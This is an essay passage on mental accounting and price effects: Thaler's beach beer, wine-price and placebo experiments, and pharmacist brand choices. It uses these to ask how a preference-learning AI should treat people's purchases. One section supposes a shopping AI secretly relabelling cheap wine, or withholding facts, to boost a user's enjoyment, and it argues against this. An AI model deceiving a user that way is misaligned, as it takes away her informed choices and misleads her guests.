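### A beer from the hotel

The obvious defence of Nadia's lower bid is that she is buying the service along with the bar. Thaler's *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985) describes a case in which the buyer gets no service. Thaler asked people on a course for executives, all regular beer drinkers, to imagine lying on a beach on a hot day, wanting a cold bottle of their favourite brand. A friend who is going to make a phone call offers to bring one back from the only place nearby that sells beer. The friend warns that it might be expensive and asks how much they are willing to pay. He will buy the beer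 only if it costs no more than that, and he can't bargain.

The place was "a fancy resort hotel" for some of the executives and "a small, run-down grocery store" for the others. The median answer was $2.65 for the hotel and $1.50 for the store.

The drinker never leaves the beach, so she neither enjoys the hotel nor puts up with the store. As with the BDM rule, she has no reason to misstate her limit. Thaler reports that a large gap remained even when he explained this at length. But nobody bought a beer, so the answers are hypothetical.

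If the gap is a mistake, it could lead people to pay too much for a beer or to pass up one worth buying. At $2, the typical person in the store group would go without a beer that the typical person in the hotel group would have bought.

### The worth of the good and the worth of the deal

Thaler's explanation is that a purchase gives a buyer two kinds of satisfaction. Acquisition utility depends on what the good is worth to her compared with what she pays. Transaction utility depends on whether the price seems a good deal, which she judges against a reference price, meaning the price she expects or considers fair. If *w* is the worth of the good to her, *p* the price and *r* the reference price, a simple version is

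total satisfaction = (*w* − *p*) + (*r* − *p*).

If she buys whenever the total is above zero, the most she will pay is halfway between *w* and *r*.

Suppose a beer on the beach is worth £4 to Nadia, and she thinks £5 is a normal price at the hotel and £2 at the store. She will pay up to £4.50 for the hotel's beer and £3 for the store's. If both charge £3.50, the hotel's beer gives her 50p + £1.50 = £2 of satisfaction. The store's gives her 50p − £1.50 = −£1, so she refuses a beer that is worth more to her than it costs. She can also make the opposite mistake. At £4.40, the hotel's beer costs 40p more than it is worth to her, but it is 60p below the normal price, so she buys it.

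In Thaler's full model, losses weigh more than gains of the same size. If Nadia counts every penny of overcharging double, the most she will pay at the store drops from £3 to about £2.67. A refinement that Thaler credits to Jonathan Baron gives the deal its own weight. The model reduces to standard economics when that weight is zero, and a weight above one describes what Thaler calls pathological bargain hunters.

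He thought that the reference price depends mainly on what seems fair, which in turn depends largely on the seller's costs. To test this, he asked MBA students what they would charge for a spare ticket to a sold-out hockey match. He assumed that the price they would charge a friend was close to the price they thought fair. In the group told to imagine that they had got the ticket free and that the going price was $5, 68% would give it to a friend for nothing. In the group told that they had paid $5 and that the going price was $10, 79% would charge a friend $5. Most students in both groups would charge a stranger the going price. By this reasoning, a hotel with a large staff and a marble lobby can fairly charge more for a beer than a run-down store can.

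### Who offers the hotel more

The gap has held up in later work. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman put the question to 508 Americans online, changing the beer to soda because some participants might not drink alcohol. The average offer was $7.09 for the hotel's soda and $4.17 for the store's. A few enormous answers had inflated the hotel figure, but without the outliers the averages were still $5.56 and $3.67.

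The soda question was one of 17 they repeated on mental accounting, which is how people informally sort and judge their spending. *Mental accounting under the microscope* (Chambers, 2025) reports 11 successes, three mixed results and three failures. In *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries*, Priolo and colleagues replicated 133 of 147 similar effects and found signs that the effects may be weaker in poorer countries.

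Income seems to matter within a country as well. In *Scarcity Frames Value*, Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan (2015) asked three American samples the beer question and split each at its median income, adjusted for household size. These are the average offers:

| People analysed | Higher income, store | Higher income, hotel | Lower income, store | Lower income, hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | $4.21 | $6.09 | $5.37 | $4.44 |
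| 578 | $5.41 | $6.81 | $5.56 | $5.89 |
| 1,898 | $5.46 | $6.80 | $5.71 | $6.21 |

People with higher incomes offered the hotel between $1.34 and $1.88 more. Among people with lower incomes, the difference was not statistically significant in any sample. People with lower incomes did know that hotels are expensive, since a separate group of them expected the hotel to charge more, as people with higher incomes did.

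Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan think that people who are short of money compare the beer with other things they need, such as tomorrow's lunch or a bus fare, which cost the same wherever the beer comes from. In another study, they asked 103 people what would most influence their answer. People with lower incomes were more likely than those with higher incomes to name the things they could no longer buy, and less likely to name the place selling the beer.

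A tight budget probably reduces the difference without eliminating it. In the largest sample, people with lower incomes still offered the hotel 50 cents more, over a third of the difference among people with higher incomes. In *Scarcity improves economic valuations when cognitively salient*, Isler, Yilmaz and Dulleck (2023) tested the finding on 3,442 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, following a plan they had registered in advance. Effects like the hotel's again tended to be smaller among people whose incomes were more stretched.

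This support matters because scarcity research has a poor replication record. Collins reports in *Replicating scarcity* that only four of 20 scarcity studies gave a significant result when other researchers repeated them. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Scarcity Frames Value*, lists a failed replication from 2021 for the paper with the beer question. But that replication used the design of a different experiment in the paper, in which players of a trivia game had more or less time.

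Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan expected scarcity to protect people from anchoring too, and were surprised when it didn't. With only 95 participants, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. If the result is right, thinking about the bus fare helps a buyer ignore the hotel but not a number she has just considered, so the two effects may work differently.

### Fair dealing or a misleading cue

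Answers to the beer question may show that people care about how sellers treat them. Thaler quotes a film reviewer whose sister paid $185 of the $235 monthly rent on a shared flat, then found out that her flatmate was paying only $50. Thaler assumes the room was worth $185 to her, and the room hadn't changed, but she had good reason to be angry. A drinker who refuses to pay a run-down store $2.50 may feel the same way about being overcharged.

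Refusing an unfair price can also benefit buyers over time. Thaler notes that the National Football League sold Super Bowl tickets for $60 in 1984, when they fetched $300 or more on the black market. He argues that sellers hold prices down in this way to keep the goodwill of repeat customers. Customers who will pay a rude seller less could discipline that seller in much the same way. This reason for refusing is weaker on a beach the drinker may never visit again.

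The other reading is that people have only a vague idea of what a beer is worth to them and let the place suggest a figure. Sellers could easily exploit this. Thaler suggests that the owner of the run-down store could install a fancy bar so that people on the beach would accept a higher price, although the bar would add nothing to the beer they drink there. He also suggests that manufacturers may print a recommended price of twice the usual one to make the actual price look like a bargain. Few buyers who understood either trick would accept it as a reason to pay more.

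The income results fit this second reading better but don't prove it, because people may care about fair prices only when they aren't worried about the rent. In all three samples, though, people with lower incomes offered slightly more for the store's beer than people with higher incomes, which counts against the idea that poorer people disregard fairness only because they are short of money. Either they put up with a price that richer people resented, or they never thought it was unfair.

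Each reading is probably right about some people, but the two halves of the gap should be judged differently. Nadia can defend her refusal to let the store overcharge her, even though it leaves her thirsty. Her willingness to pay the hotel £4.40 for a beer that is worth £4 to her is harder to defend. Getting a bargain is a real pleasure, but if someone told her she was paying 40p for that feeling, she would probably lower her limit.

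### Paying for how the coffee was grown

People sometimes buy a product partly for a fact about it that they can't taste. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) tested this in an American grocery chain by changing the labels on its two most popular bulk coffees. Sales rose by almost 10% when the coffee carried a Fair Trade label instead of a generic one. Shoppers were also willing to pay more for the label, but only on the more expensive coffee. Demand for that coffee held steady when its price rose by 8%, but a 9% rise in the price of the cheaper one cut its sales by 30%.

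Some shoppers may have assumed that Fair Trade coffee tastes better. The rest want to support the treatment of farmers that the label describes. If the label turned out to be false, they could complain that they had not received what they paid for. A buyer who bids high after thinking of the number 84 could not make that complaint, because the number was not a claim about what she would receive.

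The beer falls between these cases. If the friend had found the hotel closed and bought the same bottle at the store, a drinker who had already finished it could complain only about the price.

### When is it the same bar?

If a price gap is a mistake only when the good is the same, Nadia could defend herself by saying that chocolate from a rude seller and chocolate from a polite one are different goods. Erna, a dinner guest in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, declined the last apple out of politeness. She could likewise say that taking the last apple is different from taking an apple when there is also an orange.

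But an anchored buyer can use the same defence and say that chocolate after hearing the number 100 is a different good from chocolate after hearing the number 1, and that she values the first more. The two sales really do differ, so describing the facts more fully won't refute her. But if every difference makes a new good, two bids are never for the same thing, and a price can never be a mistake.

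The philosopher John Broome raised this problem for theories of rational choice in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in a chapter, *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). In his example, a man called Maurice would choose Rome over a mountaineering trip because mountains frighten him, and home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he picks the mountains, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly.

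Maurice's preferences run in a circle, which most theories of rationality forbid. He says that staying at home after turning down Rome is not the same option as staying at home after turning down the mountains, since only the second is cowardly. With four options instead of three, the circle disappears. If people can always split options this way, no one's preferences ever break the rule against circular preferences.

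Broome limits the splitting by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is reasonable to care about cowardice, Maurice's two evenings at home are different outcomes, and his preferences are consistent. Otherwise, they are the same outcome, and he has contradicted himself.

The rule gives sensible results for chocolate. A person can reasonably prefer not to be insulted, or not to enrich someone who insults others, so the rude seller's bar may count as a different good. Hearing the number 100 gives nobody a reason to want chocolate more, so the anchored buyer is bidding for the same bar as before. Under the rule, Nadia can care about manners, but a customer who doesn't mind rudeness makes no mistake either. The rule doesn't determine how much manners should matter. If Nadia were so angry that she bid 5p, she would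 be bidding for a different good, but the amount could still be an error.

The main objection is that Broome's standard comes from outside the person's preferences. A moderate Humean asks only that preferences be consistent, but Broome's rule makes consistency depend on a prior judgement about what it is rational to care about. Broome accepts this, but argues that without a limit like his, the Humeans' demand for consistency rules nothing out, and they have to allow any preferences whatever.

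*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the moderate Humean position. It argues that standard decision theory starts from a description of the options that is supposed to contain everything relevant to the person choosing. The theory then provides a test of whether her preferences are consistent, but no test of the description. This may well save the position, but it doesn't help a value learner, which has only the bids and must decide what to put in the description.

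A Humean designer could let the buyer write the description by asking which differences matter to her. Nadia would name the seller's manners but not the number. The standard would then come from her own views rather than her bids. Victor, the imaginary buyer who wants to pay more after high numbers, would be allowed to, whereas Broome's rule would presumably overrule him. Few real buyers are like Victor, so the two approaches will rarely give different results for chocolate. They are more likely to differ over manners, where a designer who thinks that only the chocolate should count might overrule a buyer who sincerely disagrees. That seems a good reason to start with the buyer's own answer.

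### The bar that comes by post

Suppose Nadia stops going to the market and orders her chocolate by post. She has met both sellers and knows which one is rude, but she will never have to speak to him again, and the bars arrive in identical plain boxes.

If she now bids £3 for either bar, the whole £1 gap came from wanting to avoid an unpleasant encounter. If she still bids £1 less for the rude seller's bar, the encounter didn't contribute to the gap. If she bids £3 for the polite seller's bar and £2.60 for the rude seller's, the encounter accounted for about 60p of the original gap and something else for the other 40p. This assumes that her bid for the polite seller's bar stays the same, which it may not if she used to enjoy chatting to him.

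The beer question suggests that some of the gap could remain, since people offered more for beer from the hotel even though they never set foot in it. Two further changes would help to explain the remaining 40p. Nadia could taste both bars without knowing which was which, to find out whether she had doubts about the quality. She could also learn that the rude man has sold his business to someone kind. If she still bids less after both changes, neither the chocolate nor the wish to keep money from him can explain it, and the cause looks like old irritation that she still associates with the box.

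When a value learner buys online for Nadia, she never has to meet the seller, just like the postal customer. If it copies her bids from the market, it will insist on a £1 discount from every rude seller, even though she may have wanted only to avoid talking to them. It could check by asking her what she would pay for the rude man's bar if a friend offered to collect it.

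## The same wine at two prices

The executives who offered more for a beer from the hotel only imagined drinking it. If they had drunk it, they might have enjoyed it more because it came from somewhere expensive. The higher price would then have bought some real pleasure, even though the store's beer was identical.

*Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2008) tested this idea with wine. Twenty volunteers lay in a brain scanner and tasted what they thought were five Cabernet Sauvignons costing $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90 a bottle. There were only three wines. According to NEJM Clinician's *or, at least, wines by their price tags*, one appeared as both the $5 and the $45 bottle, another as both the $10 and the $90 bottle, and the third only as the $35 bottle. The researchers told the volunteers that the study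 was about how tasting time affects flavour.

The volunteers rated the same wine as more pleasant, but not more intense, when they thought it cost more. Eight weeks later they tasted the wines again without prices, and Plassmann and colleagues report no differences in how much they liked them. Caltech's *Wine study shows price influences perception* reports instead that they liked the cheapest wine best. In both accounts, the more expensive wines had no advantage without their prices.

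### What the scan can show

The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which indicate how active each part of the brain is. Many researchers think the medial orbitofrontal cortex registers how pleasant an experience is. This region was more active when the same wine had the higher price.

Marginal Revolution's *Wining about Neuroeconomics* (2008) asks why researchers need a scanner when they could ask people which wine they like. One reason is that people may not answer honestly. Beervana's *Cost and Experience* (2009) quotes the researchers' worry that a taster might think it inappropriate to tell them that a cheaper wine tastes better. A scan helps because brain activity is harder to fake than a rating.

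Still, the scan doesn't prove that the volunteers felt more pleasure. Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, told Caltech that the extra activity was, strictly speaking, the only hard finding, though he found it difficult to believe that the experience itself had not changed. The volunteers also saw the price before they tasted the wine, and the brain's valuation regions respond to expected rewards as well as to current ones. Some of the activity could therefore reflect the expectation of a good wine.

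Rangel also suggested why a brain might use the price. Signals from the tongue and nose are noisy, so it makes sense to combine them with other evidence about quality. Suppose a drinker would give a wine 4 out of 10 on taste alone, but its price leads her to expect an 8. If the price gets a quarter of the weight, the result is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. A wine competition judge who reasoned this way would be estimating quality, and a false price would make the estimate worse. For someone drinking the wine with dinner, the 5 may be how much she actually enjoys it.

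### Whether the high price helps or the low price hurts

A similar experiment found the same effect. In *How context alters value*, Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017) gave 30 people identical wines labelled with different prices, again in a scanner. The average rating was 5.21 when the wine supposedly cost €18 and 4.19 when it supposedly cost €3. The scale ran from 1 to 9, according to HappyNeuron's *Is expensive wine really better?* It made no difference whether people had to pay for what they drank.

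A week later, the same people tasted the wines without prices and rated them 5.03 on average. The low price had therefore reduced their enjoyment by about 0.8 points, while the high price had increased it by only about 0.2, too little to distinguish from chance. This comparison is a little uncertain, because people may rate wine differently when they drink it through a tube in a scanner.

Schmidt and colleagues also found that activity in the brain's valuation regions and the front of the prefrontal cortex partly accounted for the link between price and rating. Since they did not alter this activity directly, they could not show that it caused the higher ratings. They caution that similar brain activity in two experiments does not necessarily mean that the same mental process occurred in both.

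*Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues, 2021) reports a test outside the laboratory. At a public evening at the University of Basel, 140 visitors tasted three Italian reds that cost 10, 32 and 65 Swiss francs. Each person tasted all three without prices and again with prices, some of which were false. Telling people that the 10-franc wine cost 40 francs made them rate it as more pleasant, but telling them that the 65-franc wine cost 16 francs had no effect. True prices made no difference to how pleasant people found the wines.

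This is nearly the reverse of the scanner result, where the low price accounted for most of the effect. Almenberg and Dreber (2011) found the same pattern as in Basel. A high price disclosed before tasting raised the ratings, though only among women, and a low price did not reduce them. Differences between the wines may partly explain the conflict. In Basel the false high price was on a cheap wine and the false low price on an expensive one, whereas each wine in the scanner study was presented at both high and low prices.

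A high price can also lower people's ratings of a wine if the wine is poor, as Gneezy, Gneezy and Lauga (2014) found in experiments at a winery. They suggest that people expect more from a wine with a high price and mark it down when it falls short.

All of these experiments measured enjoyment, but Goldstein (2020), in *Half-Blind Tasting*, also asked people what they would pay. He poured wine from two identical bottles, one in plain view with its true price and the other in a brown paper bag, and let people assume the wines were different. When the price was $50, 59% preferred the wine from the visible bottle, and on average people would pay $4.78 more for it. When the price was $5, only 26% preferred the wine from the visible bottle, and people would pay $2.19 less for it.

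Goldstein concludes that a low price hurts more than a high one helps. The participants' choices support this, but the dollar amounts suggest the opposite. The pilot had only 53 participants, mostly economics graduate students and professors, and 18 of them tasted the $50 wine. Participants had to choose a favourite, so those who noticed no difference may have chosen by price.

### Without the label

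People who don't know the price seem to get no more pleasure from expensive wine than from cheap wine. In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States, where 506 people tried 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150. Neither the taster nor the person pouring knew what the wine was. Tasters rated each wine bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4.

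About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course. For the rest, the researchers estimated

rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying the price by ten adds about 2.3 to ln(price), so it lowers the predicted rating by 0.11, or roughly four points on a 100-point scale. For trained tasters, the same increase in price raises the prediction by about seven points, though that result is only weakly significant.

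These effects are small. Price and training together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings. Most of the wines were also cheap. When Goldstein and colleagues removed the top and bottom tenths of the price range, the remaining wines cost between $6 and $15, so the study provides much less evidence about whether a $100 bottle is worth it.

Wines may still taste different to ordinary drinkers despite this result. If one person loves a sharp white and another loves a heavy red, their ratings can cancel out in the average. A value learner could still learn which wines someone likes from her own blind ratings, and it should trust those more than the price or an expert's score. It is less clear what the learner should do if she plans to take a wine course, because Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether training creates a taste for expensive wine or attracts people who already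 have one.

### Vinegar in the beer

A drinker who rates a wine higher because of its price may have enjoyed it more, or she may have enjoyed it no more than she would have at a lower price and then decided that such an expensive wine must be good. In *Try It, You'll Like It*, Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006) separated these possibilities in an experiment with beer. They asked pub customers to compare ordinary beer with "MIT brew", the same beer plus a few drops of balsamic vinegar, and varied when the customers learned about the vinegar. According to Science Codex's *Strange Brew*, nearly 400 people took part at two pubs in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

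One group never learned about the vinegar, another learned before tasting, and a third learned after tasting but before choosing a favourite. If knowing about the vinegar affects only people's judgement of the beer, it should put off both informed groups, because both know when they choose. If it affects the experience of drinking the beer, it should put off only the group that knew before tasting.

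Telling people about the vinegar significantly reduced their liking for the beer only when they were told before the first sip. This suggests that the news changed the experience itself, since people told later knew the same unappetising fact but had already enjoyed the beer.

Williams (2007), in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, points out that people who knew about the vinegar may have gulped the beer down to avoid tasting it. Their experience would still have changed, but because they paid less attention to the flavour, not because it seemed different. For a value learner whose goal is for people to enjoy their drinks, this distinction mainly affects the choice of remedy, since someone who gulps could try sipping.

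The main conclusion is also open to question because the pub customers may have made up their minds by the time they learned about the vinegar, and then been reluctant to change their answer. If so, the news could have had no effect when it came late, even if earlier news affected only people's judgement and not the taste they experienced. In a pilot for his own version of the experiment, Williams found that many people blurted out their preference before anyone asked. He then kept his question secret until people had finished tasting full-strength and diluted lemonade, and found weak support for the original result among men but none among women.

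The people who knew about the vinegar were right about what was in the beer, and they enjoyed it less because they knew. So knowing more does not always make a drink more enjoyable, and a blind rating is not automatically the drinker's real opinion. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports a similar effect with smell. People found the same odour more pleasant when the label on a screen was "cheddar cheese" than when it was "body odour", though most people would want to know which one they were smelling.

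### A painkiller for ten cents

Price may also affect pain relief. In 2008, Waber, Ariely and colleagues gave 82 people light electric shocks to the wrist before and after they took a pill. The pill was a placebo, but a brochure described it as a newly approved painkiller. Half the participants read that it cost $2.50 a dose, and half read that it had been marked down to 10 cents, with no reason given (Duke Today, 2008).

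Pain fell for 85% of people given the full-price pill and 61% of those given the discounted one. Shock MD's *Why it is better not to tell your patient the price* (2008) gives 95% confidence intervals of about 75% to 96% for the first group and 46% to 76% for the second. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain.

The percentages count everyone whose average pain fell, however slightly, so they don't show how much relief the higher price gave. Some people may also have got used to the shocks, although that should have happened in both groups. A brief shock in a laboratory is also not much like an illness. Someone with a bad back has weeks to find out whether a pill works, and the effect of a pill with a real drug in it might depend less on its price.

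### What Clara's twelve pounds would buy

Suppose Clara is buying wine for a dinner party. A merchant sells the same wine under two labels, normally charging £8 for the plain bottle and £30 for the grand one. Clara doesn't know that the wine is the same. She would pay up to £8 for the plain bottle and up to £20 for the grand one.

The £12 gap could have three parts:

- **Pleasure caused by the label, £4.** When Clara drinks both wines at home with the labels showing, she enjoys the grand one more. The difference is about as large as the one between two other wines she has tasted blind, and she would pay £4 more for the better of those.
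- **The wish to serve something costly, £3.** After she learns that the wines are identical, the grand label no longer improves the taste for her. She would still pay £11 for that bottle, because her guests will see it on the table.
- **Inferred quality, £5.** This is the rest of the gap. Clara was paying it for a better wine than the bottle contained.

Real motives are harder to separate. For example, pride in serving an expensive wine may be part of why it tastes better. But even a rough division is useful, because a value learner should treat the parts differently.

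The £5 depends on a belief that the learner can check. Using price as a sign of quality is reasonable in general, unlike using the last digits of a social security number. Goldstein and colleagues cite a review of 1,200 product markets, which found that higher prices went with higher quality ratings in most of them, though the strength of the link varied widely. Marginal Revolution suggests that researchers choose wine because most people can't tell good from bad, and doubts that anyone would enjoy a $5,000 car more after hearing that it cost $45,000. For wine, the learner has better evidence than the price, so it should not spend the £5.

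The extra £3 reflects Clara's preference about the dinner, not a mistake about the wine. If the learner bought the plain bottle and served it in a decanter, Clara would not get what she wanted, however much her guests enjoyed it. The learner could ask her how much the label matters to her, since she may care less about it when her guests are old friends.

The £4 is the hardest part, because telling Clara the truth takes away something she was enjoying. The grand bottle is worth £8 + £4 + £3 = £15 to her while she doesn't know, and £11 once she does. Suppose the merchant offers it to her for £13. If she doesn't know, she buys it and comes out £2 ahead, but if someone tells her, she turns it down and loses that gain. At £18 she would still buy it without knowing, since her limit is £20, but telling her would prevent a £3 loss.

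A learner that cared only about enjoyment would therefore keep quiet when the price was £13 and speak up when it was £18. One that followed Clara's informed preference would never pay more than £11. The informed standard works well for an anchored bid, because a buyer loses no pleasure when she learns to ignore a random number. In Clara's case, it leaves out pleasure she would have had. But the enjoyment standard has a worse problem, because the system would decide what she may know about her own shopping.

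The learner would do better to ask her in advance whether she wants to know when a cheaper bottle contains the same wine. Asking this doesn't spoil her enjoyment of any particular bottle. She might say yes for everyday wine and no for her anniversary. If she hasn't answered, the learner should tell her, because it is her money.

The learner can also look for pleasure that doesn't depend on a mistake. *Effects of social sustainability signaling on neural valuation signals and taste-experience* reports that people in an experiment found identical chocolate more pleasant with a Fair Trade label. If the label is true, their extra pleasure comes from a fact about the chocolate. Khan (2010), in *The essence of pleasure*, summarises psychologist Paul Bloom's similar view that people's enjoyment of a thing often depends on its history and what they believe it is. Clara might enjoy the plain bottle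 more if she knew it came from a village she once visited.

Clara needs to see the price when she buys the wine, but even saying nothing about it at dinner could help. In the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, people liked the wine almost as much without a price as they did at €18.

### May it relabel cheap wine?

Suppose the learner could buy the plain bottle for £8 and secretly put the grand label on it. Clara would drink the same wine, save money and still get the £4 of extra pleasure. If only her enjoyment at dinner counted, this would be better than any honest purchase.

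But the false label would also affect her later decisions. She might pay £20 for the grand bottle the next time she shopped for herself, or give one to a friend as an expensive present. She wanted to serve something costly and would not know that she hadn't. Her guests, who never asked the system for anything, would be deceived too.

It would also spoil the system's evidence, because if Clara praised the wine, the system could not tell whether she liked the wine or the label it had put on the bottle. It might then buy more of a wine she would not otherwise choose, and need more false labels to keep her happy.

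The trick may not work for long either. According to Marginal Revolution, sellers probably can't exploit the link between price and quality indefinitely, and the winery experiments suggest that a high price on a poor wine can make it less enjoyable. If Clara found out, she might stop believing true labels too. Leonard Lee similarly said of his vinegar beer, in Live Science's *Good Beer Not Just a Matter of Taste*, that customers can feel tricked if they don't know what they are drinking.

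So the learner should not relabel the wine without her permission, which she could give, for instance, by asking it to mix up the labels now and then as a game. The tasters in Basel learned about the false prices only afterwards, and all 140 then let the researchers use their ratings. They tolerated one small deception in an experiment, but that doesn't show they would accept it from a system that did their shopping. These experiments also have not shown that the extra pleasure would survive if people had agreed to false prices in advance.

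The case for a false price is stronger for the painkiller, since relief from pain matters more than a nicer glass of wine. Malani (2008) notes that such effects have important implications for law and regulation, but that few legal writers had considered them. A false price can also do harm, because a patient who believes that a 10-cent pill costs $2.50 may ration it or go without. A system that orders her medicine can show her the true price when she pays and leave the discount off the label she reads when she takes the pill.

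## Headache pills and sugary drinks: informed buyers as the yardstick

Clara overpaid for the grand label because she didn't know that both bottles held the same wine. Economists who study real purchases can't see what buyers believe, but they can compare ordinary buyers with those who know more about the product. If pharmacists rarely pay extra for branded aspirin, other people who pay extra may be making a mistake.

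Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) made this comparison in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*. In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 on its website for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, which had the same dose and active ingredient. The extra $4.30 might buy something real, such as more reliable manufacturing or the comfort of a familiar name. Shoppers might also overestimate what they get for it.

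Suppose Bayer costs $4.30 more than the store's tablets, and a shopper believes it is worth $5 more to her when it is really worth only $1 more. She buys Bayer and loses $3.30 by not buying the store's tablets. If she believes Bayer is worth $3 more when it is really worth $5 more, she buys the store's tablets and misses a gain of 70 cents. If she believes it is worth $3 more when it is really worth $1 more, she is still wrong about Bayer, but she buys the right packet and loses nothing.

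### What pharmacists and chefs buy

The data came from a panel run by the research company Nielsen, in which American households scan the barcodes of what they buy. The data covered 77 million shopping trips by about 125,000 households between 2004 and 2011. Bronnenberg and colleagues surveyed many of these households about their occupations, and in 2011 also asked them to pick the active ingredient of five brands of headache pill from a list. People got 59% right on average, while nurses got 85%, pharmacists 89% and doctors 90%.

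Store brands made up 74% of the headache pills the average household bought, and 91% in households where a pharmacist did most of the shopping. The remaining 9% may not show that pharmacists will pay more for a name brand, since someone else in the household may have bought those pills, or the store brand may have sold out.

Income complicates the comparison because richer households buy more national brands. The researchers therefore compared households with similar incomes and other characteristics that shopped in the same chain, area and quarter. The store-brand share was still 15 percentage points higher when the main shopper was a pharmacist or doctor. It was 19 points higher among people who could name every active ingredient than among people who could name none, although this may be because thrifty shoppers read more labels.

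Pharmacists and doctors might buy differently for reasons other than knowledge. If employee discounts or free samples explained the difference, it should disappear among those without a current job, but it was still 14 points. If pharmacists and doctors were just thriftier, they should also buy more store-brand salt and sugar, and they did not. Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and fully agreed that store brands were just as safe, the difference fell to 3 points, which could be chance, as we would expect if knowledge explained most of the difference.

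Chefs provide a similar comparison for salt, sugar and baking soda. They chose store brands for 77% of these purchases, compared with 60% for the average household, a difference of 12 points after the same kind of adjustment. But chefs' store-brand share was also 11 points higher for headache pills. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of a chef's knowledge carries over to other products. Chefs may instead care less about brands in general, in which case part of the difference for sugar does not come from knowing about sugar.

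### How much of the premium is a mistake

Bronnenberg and colleagues conclude that misinformation explains a good part of the extra people pay for national brands of health products, but matters far less for most food and drink. They use a model to estimate what would happen if everyone chose health products as pharmacists and doctors do, and food as chefs do, rather than reducing the effect to one percentage. The table shows the results if prices stayed the same. The last column is the change in consumer surplus, which is what the goods are worth to shoppers minus what they pay.

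| Products | National brands' share now | Share if everyone chose like an expert | Shoppers' gain, as a share of current spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache remedies | 25.8% | 11.7% | 3.8% |
| Other health products | 43.5% | 37.0% | 3.3% |
| Salt, sugar and baking soda | 40.4% | 31.1% | 0.2% |
| Other food and drink | 57.5% | 56.5% | 0.4% |

Shoppers would spend 13.5% less on headache remedies but gain only 3.8%. The rest of the saving would be offset by the loss of the national brands, which in the model give even experts some benefit. A value learner that always bought the cheapest equivalent pill and counted the whole saving as a benefit would overstate how much it had helped.

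The same caution applies to the paper's larger figure, the $44 billion a year less that American households would spend if they switched to a store brand whenever they could. Much of that extra spending cannot be a mistake by the experts' standard, since chefs hardly differ from other people in how often they buy store brands in most of the 241 food and drink categories. Chefs bought more store brands than other people in 148 categories and fewer in 93. But chefs may make some of the same mistakes as everyone else, and comparing the two groups would not reveal those.

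The model predicts that if manufacturers responded to better-informed shoppers, national headache brands would cut their prices from about six times the cost of production to less than four times. Shoppers' gain would rise to 15% of current spending, though this estimate is very uncertain, and the national brands would win back a 29% share. Paying extra for Bayer is therefore not a mistake in itself, since a fully informed shopper might refuse to pay $4.30 extra but happily pay $1.

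All these estimates assume that informed and uninformed shoppers would get the same benefit from each product. Bronnenberg and colleagues tried to make this plausible by comparing only products that matched on every feature Nielsen recorded, apart from brand and pack size. They also found that health workers and other people made similar choices between types of pill, such as tablets and gelcaps. If doctors care more about the quality of medicine than other people do, they should be more willing to pay for a better brand, so the comparison would understate the mistake. The model also assumes that information doesn't change how well a pill works for someone. That would be false if believing in a brand relieves pain, as the experiment with the discounted painkiller suggests.

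### Asking the same people twice

Comparing each person with herself avoids the need to find an expert with the same tastes. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this with light bulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs used a quarter of the electricity of traditional incandescent ones and lasted about eight times as long, but in 2010 they were in only 28% of the American household sockets that could take them. Many people disliked the bulbs, and others may not have known or thought about how much they would save.

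In an online experiment, 1,533 people from across the United States each had $10 to spend. They chose between one fluorescent bulb and four incandescent ones at 15 pairs of prices, read two screens of information and then made the same 15 choices again. The researchers then carried out one of the 30 choices, picked at random.

The main screen showed that eight years of light cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one. Participants then had to work out the difference, and were shown the answer if they failed twice. A control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings.

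Before receiving the information, people would on average pay $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulb than for the incandescent pack. The information raised this difference by $2.30. At equal prices, about 77% of informed participants chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group.

Allcott and Taubinsky use the change to measure the original mistake. This assumes that the information is what they call a pure nudge, meaning that it corrects people's beliefs and draws their attention to energy costs but has no other effect. They consider this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach and tested it in several ways.

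Participants might have bought the fluorescent bulb to please the researchers. To check this, the researchers also told some of them about its mercury and slow warm-up, which made it less obvious which answer the researchers wanted. These participants' willingness to pay rose by almost as much as that of participants who weren't told about the drawbacks. Others might have stuck to their first choices to look consistent, but people who chose only after reading the information showed about the same demand.

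Some people may also not have taken in the information. In a survey after the experiment, only about 30% of those who had read the main screen gave a savings figure that matched the one shown there. That group's willingness to pay had risen by about a third more than average, so the $2.30 may be too low.

In a field test in four large shops, by contrast, research assistants gave some customers information about energy costs, and it had no statistically significant effect on what they bought. The researchers estimate that the information raised the fluorescent bulbs' share by no more than about five percentage points. They suggest that the shops already provided some information and that customers had more to distract them. A value learner that measured people's mistakes in an online survey could easily overcorrect for them in a shop.

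### Who should lose their old bulbs?

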